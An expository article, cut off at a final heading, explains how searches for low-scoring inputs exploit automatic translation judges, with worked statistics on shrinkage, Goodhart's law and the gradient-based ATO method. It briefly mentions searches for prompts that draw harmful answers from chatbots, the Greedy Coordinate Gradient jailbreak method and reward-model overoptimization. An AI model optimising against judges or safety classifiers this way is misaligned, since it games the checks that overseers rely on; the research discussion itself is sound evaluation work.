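# How searches for low-scoring inputs exploit automatic quality judges

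## How a search for low-scoring inputs works

Automatic evaluation means letting one program score the output of another. Machine translation developers rely on it because they cannot pay professional translators to grade every new version when they release one every few weeks. In recent years researchers have also used these scoring programs to search for texts on which a translation system scores badly, hoping to find out what the system cannot do. An optimisation procedure carries out the search. Safety researchers search in much the same way for prompts that draw harmful answers from a chatbot. How informative a low score is depends on its cause, which may be something other than a weakness in the system.

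The search has four parts. There is an input x, which in translation is the source text. The system under test, f, turns x into an output f(x), the translation. A judge J, the automatic evaluator, returns a score J(x, f(x)) that stands in for the quality a careful human reader would find. And an optimiser tries out inputs, looking for the one with the lowest score:

x* = arg min J(x, f(x)), over all inputs x that the search allows.

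*Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts* (Zouhar, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple version called MT-breaker. It starts with a seed text, an ordinary passage from an existing test set, which the translation system translates. A large language model receives the text and its translation and edits the text to make it harder to translate. The system translates the new version, and the language model receives the full history and edits again. This repeats for a fixed number of rounds, typically ten. At the end, a judge scores every version, and the program keeps the lowest-scoring one.

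One seed reads "Going back up tomorrow and we're doing stalls and slow flight." The search turned it into "Going back up tomorrow; we're doing stalls and spins, and then some unusual attitudes." The writer is evidently learning to fly. In aviation, attitude is the aircraft's orientation relative to the horizon, and pilots train to recover from unusual attitudes. A system that read "attitudes" in the everyday sense would produce a sentence about strange opinions, and a good judge would score it low.

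The same loop can use other optimisers. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues, 2026) swaps words by following gradients. *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues, 2026) trains a rewriting model by reinforcement learning. *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (Xu, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) samples web texts topic by topic.

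### Why researchers search

People usually search for low-scoring inputs because standard test sets have become too easy. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (Proietti and colleagues, 2025) examined the human scores from the 2024 round of WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. The best system for each language almost always scored between 90 and 100 out of 100, and on nearly every text at least one system scored that high. Such a test doesn't show what a system gets wrong or which of two strong systems is better. The organisers of the 2025 round subtitled their report, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". Experts can write harder tests by hand, but Xu and colleagues point out that developers tune their systems to those too, until they also become too easy.

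The other motive is that averages hide rare but serious failures. A translation system can do well on a thousand sentences and reverse the meaning of a dosage instruction in the next one. In safety testing the average matters even less, since people who want a harmful answer will keep trying until they get it. Random sampling is a slow way to find such cases. Zouhar and colleagues interviewed practitioners who look for them by hand, and found that they enter something, look at the output, and change the input in whatever direction seems promising. The automatic loop follows the same steps but uses J, instead of a person, to judge whether the output is bad.

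### What the judges take in, and what they learned from

Most translation judges are neural networks trained to predict human ratings, most of which come from WMT. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes three rating methods. In direct assessment (DA), mostly non-expert raters score each translation from 0 to 100. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark each error and its severity. A minor error usually adds 1 point and a major one 5, so 0 is perfect and higher scores are worse. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), which WMT introduced in 2024, expert raters mark the errors and then give an overall score from 0 to 100.

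A reference-based judge compares a translation with a human translation of the same source text. That suits a fixed test set, but a search that invents thousands of new texts has no human translations to compare with. Most searches therefore use quality estimation, which scores a translation from only the source text and the translation itself. Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022) introduced one such judge, CometKiwi, in the paper *CometKiwi*. Unbabel warns in the model's documentation, *WMT22 COMETKiwi DA*, that results are unreliable for languages outside a stated list.

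xCOMET (Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues, 2023), another widely used judge, works with or without a reference. It predicts a score and marks the stretches of the translation that it classifies as errors. It then converts those marks into part of the score. It adds 1 for each minor error, 5 for each major one and 10 for each critical one, subtracts the total from 25 and divides the result by 25. One minor and one major error give (25 − 6)/25 = 0.76, and a total of 25 or more gives 0.

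Google's MetricX predicts the MQM penalty itself. Its developers found that learned judges often missed gross faults, such as a fluent translation of a different text. In *MetricX-24*, Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) therefore added artificial examples to the training data, such as empty translations, gibberish and translations with a sentence missing. These examples alter only the translation, so they give the judge no practice with good translations of strange source texts, which a search for low scores tends to produce.

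A prompted language model can also serve as a judge, without training on ratings. Kocmi and Federmann (2023), in *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, asked GPT models to score translations from 0 ("no meaning preserved") to 100 ("perfect meaning and grammar"), and named the method GEMBA. A later variant, *GEMBA-MQM* (2023), has the model mark individual errors instead. The prompt names the target language, which helps with a known problem in trained quality estimation, where fluent text in the wrong language can get a good score.

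Difficulty estimators don't use the translation. Sentinel, the best known, predicts from the source text alone how well systems will translate it. It was first built as a control. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) describes a family of sentinel metrics, each of which gets only the source, only the translation or only the reference, so a fair comparison of judges should rank them low. Proietti and colleagues then found that the source-only version was good at picking out hard texts. They measured how closely its ordering of texts matched the ordering by human scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. An improved Sentinel reached 0.182, against 0.121 for counting words. Both figures are low, but even an oracle limited to one score per source text reached only 0.224, because difficulty also depends on the target language and the system. With Sentinel as judge, J(x, f(x)) becomes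 J(x), and the search never runs the system under test. It finds texts that are predicted to translate badly, and someone still has to translate them to check the prediction.

Safety testing also uses automatic judges called safety classifiers, which take a chatbot's answer, usually with the user's prompt, and return a flag or a probability that the answer is harmful. Developers train them on examples that people or other models have labelled.

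The scales run in different directions:

| Judge | Takes in, besides the output | Learned from | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | source, reference or both | DA, MQM, artificial examples | 0 to 25, 0 perfect |
| MetricX-25 | source, reference or both | DA, MQM, artificial examples | 0 upwards with no cap, 0 perfect |
| xCOMET | source, reference or both | DA, MQM, artificial examples | 0 to 1, 1 perfect |
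| CometKiwi | source | DA, in some versions also MQM | 0 to 1, 1 perfect |
| GEMBA | source, optionally a reference | no ratings, only a prompt | 0 to 100, 100 perfect |
| Sentinel | source only, no output | DA and MQM | no fixed range, lower means harder |
| Safety classifier | usually the prompt | labelled examples | probability of harm, high is bad |

Published scores need careful reading because researchers often reverse or rescale them. The WMT25 organisers print MetricX with a minus sign, so −5.7 is better than −18.4. Zouhar and colleagues rescale it to a range of 0 to 100, where 100 is perfect, and Xu and colleagues subtract quality from 100 and call the result difficulty. Human ratings also vary. According to *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy* (2025), the MQM scores from 2022 run from −25 to 0 for English to German, but for English to Russian they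 go up to 100 and have no lower limit. From here on, a low score means a bad one, whatever the judge's original scale.

All these judges are more reliable on averages than on single texts. Kocmi and Federmann had GPT-4 score translations without reference translations. Its average scores over a whole test set put pairs of translation systems in the same order as the professional raters 87.6 percent of the time, equivalent to a rank correlation of about 0.75. On individual translations, the correlation was between 0.31 and 0.41, depending on the language pair. Kocmi and Federmann suspect that ties explain part of the gap, since about 60 percent of the scores were exactly 95, but the best trained judges did only slightly better. Developers use the average to compare two systems, while a search acts on the score of one text at a time.

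### Goodhart's law, in both directions

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A judge's scores agree with human opinion on ordinary translations because the features that affect the scores go together with quality in those translations. An optimiser works only on the score, so it will change the score without changing the quality if that is easier.

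The familiar case is an output tuned to score too high. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, searched for the translations that the judge Prism-src scores highest. One German sentence says that a man is not ill but has "einen mächtigen Kater", a bad hangover. *Kater* also means tomcat. The search found "one powerful cat", which scored −0.4, while the correct human translation scored −1.6 (higher is better). Something similar may happen in competitions. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warned that some entrants had optimised their systems for the judges used for the ranking. The system that ranked first for all but one language pair did considerably worse when human raters scored it.

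A search for low-scoring inputs reverses this. The optimiser chooses x but has no control over the output the system produces from it. The search exploits scores that are too low, whereas tuning outputs exploits scores that are too high. The judge made both errors on the hangover sentence, scoring the "cat" translation too high and the "hangover" translation too low. If a system under test had produced the human translator's version, a search for low scores could have picked out that German sentence as a weakness of the system, although the translation was right.

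A deflated score is also harder to catch than an inflated one. Users and human raters will eventually test whether a translation is as good as its inflated score. But a deflated score on an invented text looks like what the researcher was searching for, and there is no human translation to contradict it.

### Four explanations of a low score

Write Q(x, y) for the quality that careful human raters would assign to output y for input x, on the same scale as J, and M for the top of that scale. Write Q*(x) for the quality of the best output that anyone could produce for x. The distance between a perfect score and the judge's score then splits into three parts:

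M − J(x, f(x)) = [M − Q*(x)] + [Q*(x) − Q(x, f(x))] + [Q(x, f(x)) − J(x, f(x))]

In a hypothetical case, the judge gives a translation 40 out of 100, careful raters would give it 75, and the best possible translation would earn 95. Of the 60 missing points, 5 come from the input, 20 from the system and 35 from the judge. Each missing point counts equally towards the optimiser's objective, whatever its source.

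A genuine failure is a low score that comes mainly from the middle part. The input is sound and a good output exists, but the system did not produce it. The flying lesson would be a genuine failure if the system wrote about strange opinions, because the target language has a proper term that a competent translator would find.

With a defective input, the loss lies in the first part, because the text is so malformed or meaningless that no output could be good. Kalikman and colleagues report that their unconstrained search ends in text that is hard to translate only because it is ungrammatical, incoherent or full of fragments that don't form real words. The WMT25 organisers used Sentinel to select harder documents, then checked the selection by hand and removed the garbled ones.

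The last part is the judge's error in scoring a good output. For example, the system might translate "unusual attitudes" with the correct aviation term, and a judge whose training data included few flying lessons might score it as a mistranslation. Someone who sees only the score can't tell this case from a real mistranslation.

The remaining explanation is that the edit changed the meaning, so the old standard of correctness no longer applies. Suppose a program sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and a search deletes the "not" from "I would not change a thing". The program now answers "negative", which is reasonable, but a test that keeps the original review's label counts the answer as an error. The test is using the Q of one text to grade the output for another. Translation searches that rely on quality estimation mostly avoid this problem because the judge compares the translation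 with the edited text. Kalikman and colleagues' method turned a sentence about the Iraq Study Group's report into one about an odd old man who insulted Marta at the market, but the judge can still assess whether the new sentence is translated correctly. Scoring that translation against a reference for the old sentence would make the test invalid.

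## Why the lowest scores contain the most judge error

Suppose every input in a search is sound and the judge is right on average, too harsh about as often as it is too generous. The translation with the lowest score will still usually be better than its score suggests. Picking the minimum is enough to cause this if the judge makes some errors.

Write the score as true quality plus judge error:

J = Q + ε

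Q is again the quality that careful human raters would assign. The error ε is negative when the judge is too harsh. The errors average zero over all the translations in the search, but a low Q and a negative ε both lower the score, so the lowest-scoring translation out of a thousand tends to have both.

### How much of a low score is real

The split is easy to calculate if Q and ε are independent and both follow a normal distribution. Let μ be the average quality. When the judge gives a score j, the expected true quality is

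μ + (j − μ) × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(ε))

The fraction at the end is less than 1, so quality has fallen by less than the score has. Statisticians call this shrinkage.

To derive the fraction, suppose a score lies d points below average, with quality accounting for a of those points and error for b, so a + b = d. In a normal distribution, a deviation becomes less likely as its square divided by the variance increases. The likeliest split is therefore the one that minimises a²/Var(Q) + b²/Var(ε). Setting the derivative to zero gives a/Var(Q) = b/Var(ε), so quality and error share the drop in proportion to their variances. With normal distributions, the likeliest split is also the average one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves the same formula for reward models, the judges that developers use to train chatbots. It also shows that the formula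 holds approximately for errors of any distribution that stay within a narrow range.

Suppose quality has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 6, and judge error has a standard deviation of 8. The variances are 36 and 64, so the scores have a variance of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and quality accounts for 0.36 of the score variance. The lowest of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations below the mean, so the lowest score should be about 80 − 32.4 = 47.6. The true quality of that input should be only about 0.36 × 32.4 = 11.7 points below the mean, at 68.3.

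| Inputs tried | Expected lowest score | Expected true quality of that translation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64.6 | 74.5 | about 10 |
| 1,000 | 47.6 | 68.3 | about 21 |
| 1,000,000 | 31.4 | 62.5 | about 31 |

A longer search finds worse translations, but true quality falls only about a third as fast as the score. The score also falls more slowly as the search grows, because the total drop grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of inputs. Xu and colleagues found this pattern when they simulated larger versions of their topic search, where ten times as many topics added about 5 points of difficulty. Even ten random tries lower the expected score by 15 points, so the MT-breaker study includes a best-of-ten control.

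Translations that score 47.6 have an average true quality of 68.3, with a standard deviation of 4.8, so any one of them has about a 4 percent chance of being below 60. Among 1,000 translations, the worst should have a true quality of about 60.6, but the search usually misses it because the judge gives a different translation the lowest score.

The judge in this example is not unusually bad. Its scores correlate with true quality at 0.6, which for normal variables corresponds to a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.41. GPT-4 did no better on individual translations in Kocmi and Federmann's test.

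A stronger translation system makes the problem worse. If quality has a standard deviation of 3 instead of 6, the fraction drops from 0.36 to 0.12. The lowest of 1,000 scores should then be about 52.3, which is nearly as low as before, but the translation's expected quality is 76.6, only slightly below average. People turn to these searches when standard tests have become too easy, which is when quality varies least.

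### The optimizer's curse

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in decision analysis, where people estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate. In the paper's simplest case, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1, so the highest estimate averages 0.85. A search for low scores errs in the opposite direction. If three translations are equally good and the judge error has a standard deviation of 8, the lowest of the three scores will on average be 6.8 points too low.

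The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values get further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting figures in their original paper, put it at 0.54 when neighbouring options are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. Over the same range, the chance of choosing the best option rises from 73 to 98 percent.

A 2026 blog post, also titled *The optimizer's curse*, points out that the choice may be good and only the naive estimate of its value too optimistic. The discussion under the post compares this with the winner's curse, where the lowest bidder for a contract has probably underestimated its costs. In the translation example, the lowest-scoring text is still the best one to show a human rater first, but reporting 47.6 as the quality of its translation would be a mistake.

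### When the judge makes rare, enormous errors

If translation quality and judge error are both normally distributed, a very low score usually combines a fairly bad translation with a fairly large error, because two moderate deviations are more likely than one enormous one. This changes if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential function, and quality is not. A very low score is then more likely to come from one enormous error, and the translation can be quite ordinary, so searching for the lowest score can fail to find a bad translation.

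The next table uses the same quality distribution as before and compares two kinds of judge error, both with a standard deviation of 8. The heavy-tailed error follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom.

| Score | Expected quality, normal error | Expected quality, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 64.6 | 74.5 | 72.9 |
| 47.6 | 68.3 | 75.0 |
| 31.4 | 62.5 | 76.9 |

In the right-hand column, quality goes up as the score goes down. Heavy-tailed errors also make very low scores far more common. About one input in a thousand scores 31.4 or less, compared with about one in 1.7 million when errors are normal.

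Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general result. They write about rewards that are too high, but the mathematics is the same for scores that are too low. If error and true value are independent, and the error has a sufficiently heavier tail, then the expected true value among the most extreme scores returns to the overall average. More search then adds almost nothing except error. If the error's tail falls off faster than any exponential and true value has no limit, more search keeps finding more extreme true values. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise prove that the tail of the discrepancy between a measure and the real goal determines whether pushing the measure too far is useless for that goal or harmful to it.

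It is less clear whether real judges have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, using 30,000 random strings of tokens and 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The rewards mostly looked normally distributed, though one test was ambiguous. But they measured the rewards, which are only indirect evidence of the errors, and they studied the high end of the scale. A translation judge could behave differently at the low end. In xCOMET, for instance, one falsely marked critical error removes 40 percent of the part of the score that comes from marked errors.

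Translation quality can have a heavy tail too, in which case more of the lowest scores reflect translations that really are bad. Suppose a system produces a disastrous translation once in 500 texts, while the judge scores a good translation as disastrous once in 1,000. Two thirds of the disastrous scores are then correct. If the system improves until it fails once in 5,000 texts and the judge stays the same, only about one in six is correct. False flags accumulate in the same way when testers sample a chatbot's answers many times and use a safety classifier to find the unsafe ones.

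### When the errors are no longer random

So far the judge's errors have been random, and the search has selected inputs whose scores those errors lowered. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this regressional Goodhart and argue that no inexact measure can avoid it. They distinguish it from three other ways a measure can fail when it is optimized.

In extremal Goodhart, the optimiser reaches a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that reads too low when the wind is stronger than it was built for. Taking more readings doesn't help, because they are all too low. Translation judges were trained on ratings of mostly ordinary texts, so an optimiser that writes very strange texts may reach a region where the judge scores nearly every translation too low, good or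 bad. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and adds that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because the relationship can change suddenly.

Causal Goodhart requires someone to intervene, whereas the first two kinds need only selection. Texts full of rare words might get low scores because they tend to be technical and therefore hard to translate. A search that only selects existing texts, like Xu and colleagues' search of the web, can use that connection. But editing a text can break the connection, for example by putting rare surnames into an easy sentence. The judge may still give a lower score because of the rare words, although the system only has to copy the names.

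The last kind, adversarial Goodhart, involves another party with its own aims. The standard example, probably a legend, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. A similar case in translation is a developer who tunes a system to score well with a particular judge. A search that uses the same judge may then miss that system's failures.

If the only problem were the regressional kind, with independent, normally distributed noise, true quality would keep moving in the same direction as the score, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues tested this in 2022 by optimising chatbot answers against small reward models, with a larger model standing in for human opinion. The larger model's scores rose at first, then fell as optimisation continued. So either the noise had a different distribution or there was another kind of Goodhart effect, and Gao and colleagues attribute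 the fall mainly to the extremal kind. Xu and colleagues' search had a similar result, since the texts it found when guided by MetricX became harder according to MetricX but slightly easier according to GEMBA.

### Which assumptions fail in practice

The shrinkage formula assumes that the size of the error is unrelated to quality, which can't be quite true on a scale with a maximum. The judge can't score a perfect translation above 100, so any error it makes on one is negative, and strong systems produce many nearly perfect translations.

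Even a judge that is right on average at every level of quality can give its lowest scores to ordinary translations. The following example adapts one from Kwa and colleagues to the translation numbers. Quality again has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 6. The judge is exactly right about translations below 74 or above 86, but its errors on the ordinary ones in between have a standard deviation of 12 and are not heavy-tailed. A score of 30 then almost certainly belongs to a translation with a quality of at least 74, because a translation that deserved 30 would be vastly rarer than an error of that size.

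Real searches don't draw their inputs independently. The ten versions in an MT-breaker run are all edits of one text, so if the judge misinterprets a term in the first version, the same error may recur in all ten, and they amount to fewer than ten independent draws. A guided search can also reach much lower scores than random sampling with the same number of tries, so the number of inputs is a poor measure of how strongly the search has optimised for low scores.

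### What takes the error out again

A deterministic judge gives the same translation the same score every time, with the same error, so the average of a hundred scores is still 47.6. Averaging helps a little when the judge is a prompted language model whose scores vary slightly between runs, because it removes the random part of the error, but it doesn't remove errors that recur in every run.

Having the system under test translate the text again removes more of the error, provided that the new translation is different. Some of the judge's error belongs to the particular translation and some to the source text, for example when the text uses terminology that the judge handles poorly. Suppose that the error variance of 64 consists of 40 from the text and 24 from the translation, and the quality variance of 36 consists of 24 from the text and 12 from the translation. The text then accounts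 for 64% of the total variance, so 64% of the original 32.4-point drop carries over to the new translation. Its expected score is 59.3 and its expected quality 72.2. The score is more than 11 points higher than the original translation's but still about 13 points below the new translation's expected quality.

Independent ratings of the original translation work better. Human raters whose errors are independent of the judge's would give it 68.3 on average. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) describes the general method, which uses two independent estimates for each option, for example one to choose an option and the other to report its value. A second automatic judge helps less if it was trained on the same ratings as the first. If its errors have the same spread as the first judge's and a correlation of 0.5 with them, its expected score is 58.0, which leaves half of the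 original error.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to apply the shrinkage in advance. The researcher estimates the two variances from a sample of translations that people have rated, then corrects every score with the formula. If the judge is equally reliable on all texts, the correction changes the scores but not their order. If it is less reliable on some, the order can change too. Suppose one translation scores 50 on a kind of text where the judge error has a standard deviation of 12, and another scores 60 on a kind where it is 4. The corrected scores are 74 and 66, so the second translation is probably worse. The correction depends on the assumed variances being accurate, and variances estimated from ordinary texts are a poor guide to the strange ones that an optimiser may produce.

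Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, kept the score they optimised separate from the result they reported. They trained a language model to write coding tasks that another model, the solver, would get right in one to three of eight attempts. Running the solver on every draft would have taken a lot of compute, so they based the reward on a small classifier that predicts the outcome. For the published results, they ran the solver itself on newly written tasks. The share of tasks in the target range had roughly doubled, but it was still only 20.0 percent for one solver and 12.6 percent for a larger one.

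## Replacing words by gradient until the score falls

If a judge is a neural network that anyone can download, a search can calculate which change to a text would lower the score fastest. Kalikman and colleagues did this with Sentinel, the difficulty estimator that needs only the source text. Their method, Adversarial Translation Optimization (ATO), starts from a seed text and replaces its words one at a time. ATO needs to measure how much each word adds to the difficulty so it can weigh that against fluency. A prompted language model doesn't provide this measure, so ATO doesn't prompt one for rewrites.

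### How a gradient ranks word swaps

Sentinel represents text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. The lookup can be written as a multiplication using a table with one row for each position in the text and one column for each token in the vocabulary. Each row has a 1 in the column of the token at that position and a 0 everywhere else, so multiplying the row by the embeddings of the whole vocabulary gives that token's embedding. All the later steps are differentiable, so the score has a derivative with respect to every entry in the table, including the zeros.

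Let D(t) be Sentinel's score for text t, where lower means harder, and let T(i, v) be the entry for position i and token v. One backward pass through the network computes

G(i, v) = ∂D / ∂T(i, v)

for every position and token at once. Replacing token u at position i with token v turns one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the score changes by approximately

G(i, v) − G(i, u)

At each position, u is fixed, so the tokens with the lowest G should lower the score most. For a text of 17 tokens and a vocabulary of 10,000, a single pass gives 170,000 estimates, whereas testing the swaps directly would take 170,000 runs of Sentinel.

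The gradient approximation is accurate only for very small changes, and swapping a word is a large one. ATO therefore uses the gradient to propose swaps, then computes the actual scores of the resulting texts. This approach comes from earlier attacks, mainly Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a 2023 method for finding strings that make chatbots answer harmful requests.

### One step of the search

The search works on a set of texts called the beam, so it can keep a version that isn't the best yet but may lead to a better one. The beam starts with only the seed and then grows to 50 texts. Each step has five parts:

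1. For every text in the beam, a backward pass computes the gradients for all positions and tokens.
2. The program shortlists the 200 combinations of position and token with the largest gradients. It skips punctuation and any position that it changed in the previous two steps, so that it doesn't keep swapping the same word.
3. It draws 64 new versions of each text, each with one swap. Positions with larger gradients come up more often, and the new token is a random pick from the shortlist for that position. Fifty texts give about 3,200 candidates.
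4. It scores all the candidates with the full objective.
5. It keeps the best 50, whichever text they came from, and adds 15 random ones so that the beam doesn't fill up with near copies of one text.

### Why the search drifts into nonsense

If D is the only objective, the search can choose any sequence of tokens. With 17 positions and a vocabulary of 25,000, there are more than 10^74 sequences, and hardly any of them are English. Sentinel learned from ratings of translations of real texts, so nothing in its training made its scores meaningful for sequences that aren't English.

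On real texts this does little harm. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* tested whether Sentinel favours texts full of mistakes and found a correlation of 0.12 between Sentinel's score and the number of errors per word. If anything, Sentinel rated texts with more errors as slightly easier. Yet Kalikman and colleagues report that an unconstrained search with the same estimator ends in gibberish, which fits the extremal kind of Goodhart's law.

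ATO has some protection against this. It starts from a real text, so the first swaps begin from good grammar, and it adds two penalties to the objective:

L(t) = D(t) + 20 × L_grammar(t) + 50 × L_cohesion(t)

The grammar penalty is −log P(acceptable | t). The probability comes from a classifier that Kalikman and colleagues trained on the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, a collection of sentences labelled acceptable or unacceptable. They built the classifier on XLM-RoBERTa, the same language model that Sentinel is built on, so both use the same tokens and one gradient can cover the whole objective.

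The cohesion penalty is 1 − cos(h, h̄), where h is a vector that represents the candidate and h̄ is the average of these vectors over the beam. It keeps the candidates similar to each other but not to the seed, so they can drift any distance from the seed if they move together.

The grammar penalty looks strict as defined. If the classifier gives the seed a 99 percent chance of being acceptable, a drop to 97.5 percent would add 0.3 to the objective, about as much as the whole search lowered the Sentinel score on average.

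### Two ways to keep the text readable

The whole-word variant, ATO-Direct, allows only the 9,865 English words that XLM-RoBERTa stores as single tokens, and it only replaces words that are single tokens themselves. From all the candidates in all the steps, it then selects the one with the lowest perplexity according to Qwen 2.5-72B, a large language model. For a text of n tokens, perplexity is

exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it) )

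A perplexity of 70 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 70 equally likely tokens. The selected text usually differs from the seed in one to three words.

The two-phase variant, ATO-TwoPhase, breaks the text and then repairs it. Phase 1 has the same objective but uses a vocabulary of 25,329 tokens, including fragments of words, and can also replace words that consist of several tokens. The candidate with the lowest Sentinel score goes on to Phase 2, which switches to 87,221 tokens from Qwen's vocabulary and runs the same kind of beam search for 40 steps, with perplexity as the only objective. Phase 2 doesn't measure difficulty, so the text stays difficult only if the repairs happen to leave the difficult parts alone. Phase 2 also took much longer, about 95 hours on two graphics processors, compared with about 10 hours on one for Phase 1.

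### From the Iraq Study Group to an insult at the market

Kalikman and colleagues print the successive versions of one text, starting from the seed "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today." The first swap turns "presented" into "banad", presumably because the tokenizer splits the word into "presente" and "d" and the search replaced only the first piece. The "d" remains in the later versions "magasind" and "frontd". Other swaps turn "report" into "duo" and "Iraq" into "flavor". Phase 1 ends with "bone sensitive shopping duo frontd its maya at keeping GMT today."

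No translator could do much with that word salad, so it is a defective input. The search produced it even though both penalties were active. The published trace doesn't include the classifier's output. Given how heavily the objective weights grammar, the classifier may well have rated the text as almost acceptable, in which case the search had exploited a second automatic judge. The nonsense could also have come from the random candidates, because Phase 1 picks its winner by Sentinel score alone.

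Phase 2 gradually turns this into English. One version reads "Some other shopping clerk insulted anna at the supermarket today." In a later one, a store clerk insults somebody's grandpa at the river market. The final text is "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today."

ATO's final sentence shares only the words "the", "at" and "today" with the seed, along with the basic structure of someone doing something to something at a certain place or time. The market doesn't come from the seed and probably goes back to "shopping", which Phase 1 added. Almost none of the seed's meaning is left in this example, although Kalikman and colleagues write that the two-phase variant preserves some of it. *A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation Models* (Sadrizadeh, Barbier and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier gradient attack that lowered translation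 quality while keeping the new sentence close in meaning to the old one. ATO's final sentence is effectively a new text, so the seed's origin in a real piece of news is no evidence that anyone would write the result.

The new sentence may not be hard to translate, either. An automatic difficulty rating rises from 53 to 71 percent, but the paper doesn't show any system mistranslating the sentence. It has common words in a simple order, and a competent translator would have little trouble with it.

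### What happened to the scores

The main experiment used 200 English seed texts from standard test sets, most of them 10 to 20 words long. Three systems translated them into German, Spanish, Russian, Czech and Icelandic: Google's TranslateGemma and Gemini 3 Flash, and the older, weaker NLLB-200. Because the search had optimised Sentinel's score, Kalikman and colleagues measured success with xCOMET and MetricX instead, without reference translations. *ATO* (Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues, 2026), the documentation of their code, specifies the XL versions of both.

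For comparison, the researchers paraphrased the seeds with a program called DIPPER and asked Qwen to replace two words in each seed to make it harder to translate. Thirteen people from their academic network then rated all five versions of 25 seeds for grammar and plausibility, and also rated NLLB's translations of these texts, all from 1 to 5. In the table, higher is better in every column except perplexity, and MetricX runs from 0 to 1.

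| Version | Sentinel | xCOMET | MetricX | Perplexity | Grammar (human) | Plausibility (human) | Translation (human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base text | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 69.3 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 62.4 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Two words replaced by Qwen | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 119.4 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| ATO-Direct | 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 224.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
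| ATO-TwoPhase | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 68.5 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.4 |

The two-phase texts lowered xCOMET for every system, by 0.13 for NLLB, 0.11 for Gemini and 0.09 for TranslateGemma. Average length stayed at about 17 words because each swap replaces one token with another, so the search didn't exploit Sentinel's tendency to rate longer texts as harder. The proportion of distinct words across the whole set also hardly changed, so the search wasn't inserting the same few difficult words everywhere.

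Human raters saw a much smaller effect. Their average for the translations fell from 3.8 to 3.4, on a scale where 3 is good and 4 very good. The 95 percent intervals overlap (3.5 to 4.1 for the base texts and 3.1 to 3.7 for the two-phase texts), but that doesn't rule out a difference. If the two sets of ratings are independent, the interval for the difference runs from just below 0 to about 0.8. The difference from the paraphrases is a little clearer, at 0.5 with an interval from 0.1 to 0.9. The translations probably got worse, but 25 seeds are too few to tell by how much.

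The human ratings also cast doubt on xCOMET as a measure of that decline, since its score can evidently drop by 0.13 without people finding the translations worse. On NLLB's translations, the average xCOMET score over the five languages falls from 0.90 for the base texts to 0.77 for both the two-phase texts and Qwen's two-word replacements. But the raters gave the translations of Qwen's texts 3.9, slightly more than they gave those of the originals. The comparison is rough because the xCOMET averages cover 200 seeds and the human ratings only 25.

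Random damage lowers the score even further. In another control, Kalikman and colleagues replaced two words in each seed with random common words. Averaged over the same three systems and five languages, xCOMET was about 0.75 and MetricX 0.78, compared with 0.82 on both for the two-phase search. Spoiling the text is therefore an easy way to get a low average, and a careful search also has to produce texts that are still worth translating. Nobody rated the randomly damaged texts, and the study didn't put them through Phase 2. Without that Phase 2 test, it is hard to tell how much of the final difficulty comes from Sentinel's gradient and how much from breaking and repairing a text by any method.

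xCOMET and MetricX are also less independent of Sentinel than they look, because all three learned from human ratings of WMT translations. Sentinel's original purpose was to pick up spurious correlations between features of the source text and those ratings. Perrella and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, warned that leading judges may rely on spurious correlations in their training data too. If xCOMET has learned some of the same ones, a text that gets a low score from Sentinel will tend to get a low score from xCOMET even when the translation is fine.

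### When the fluency check becomes the target

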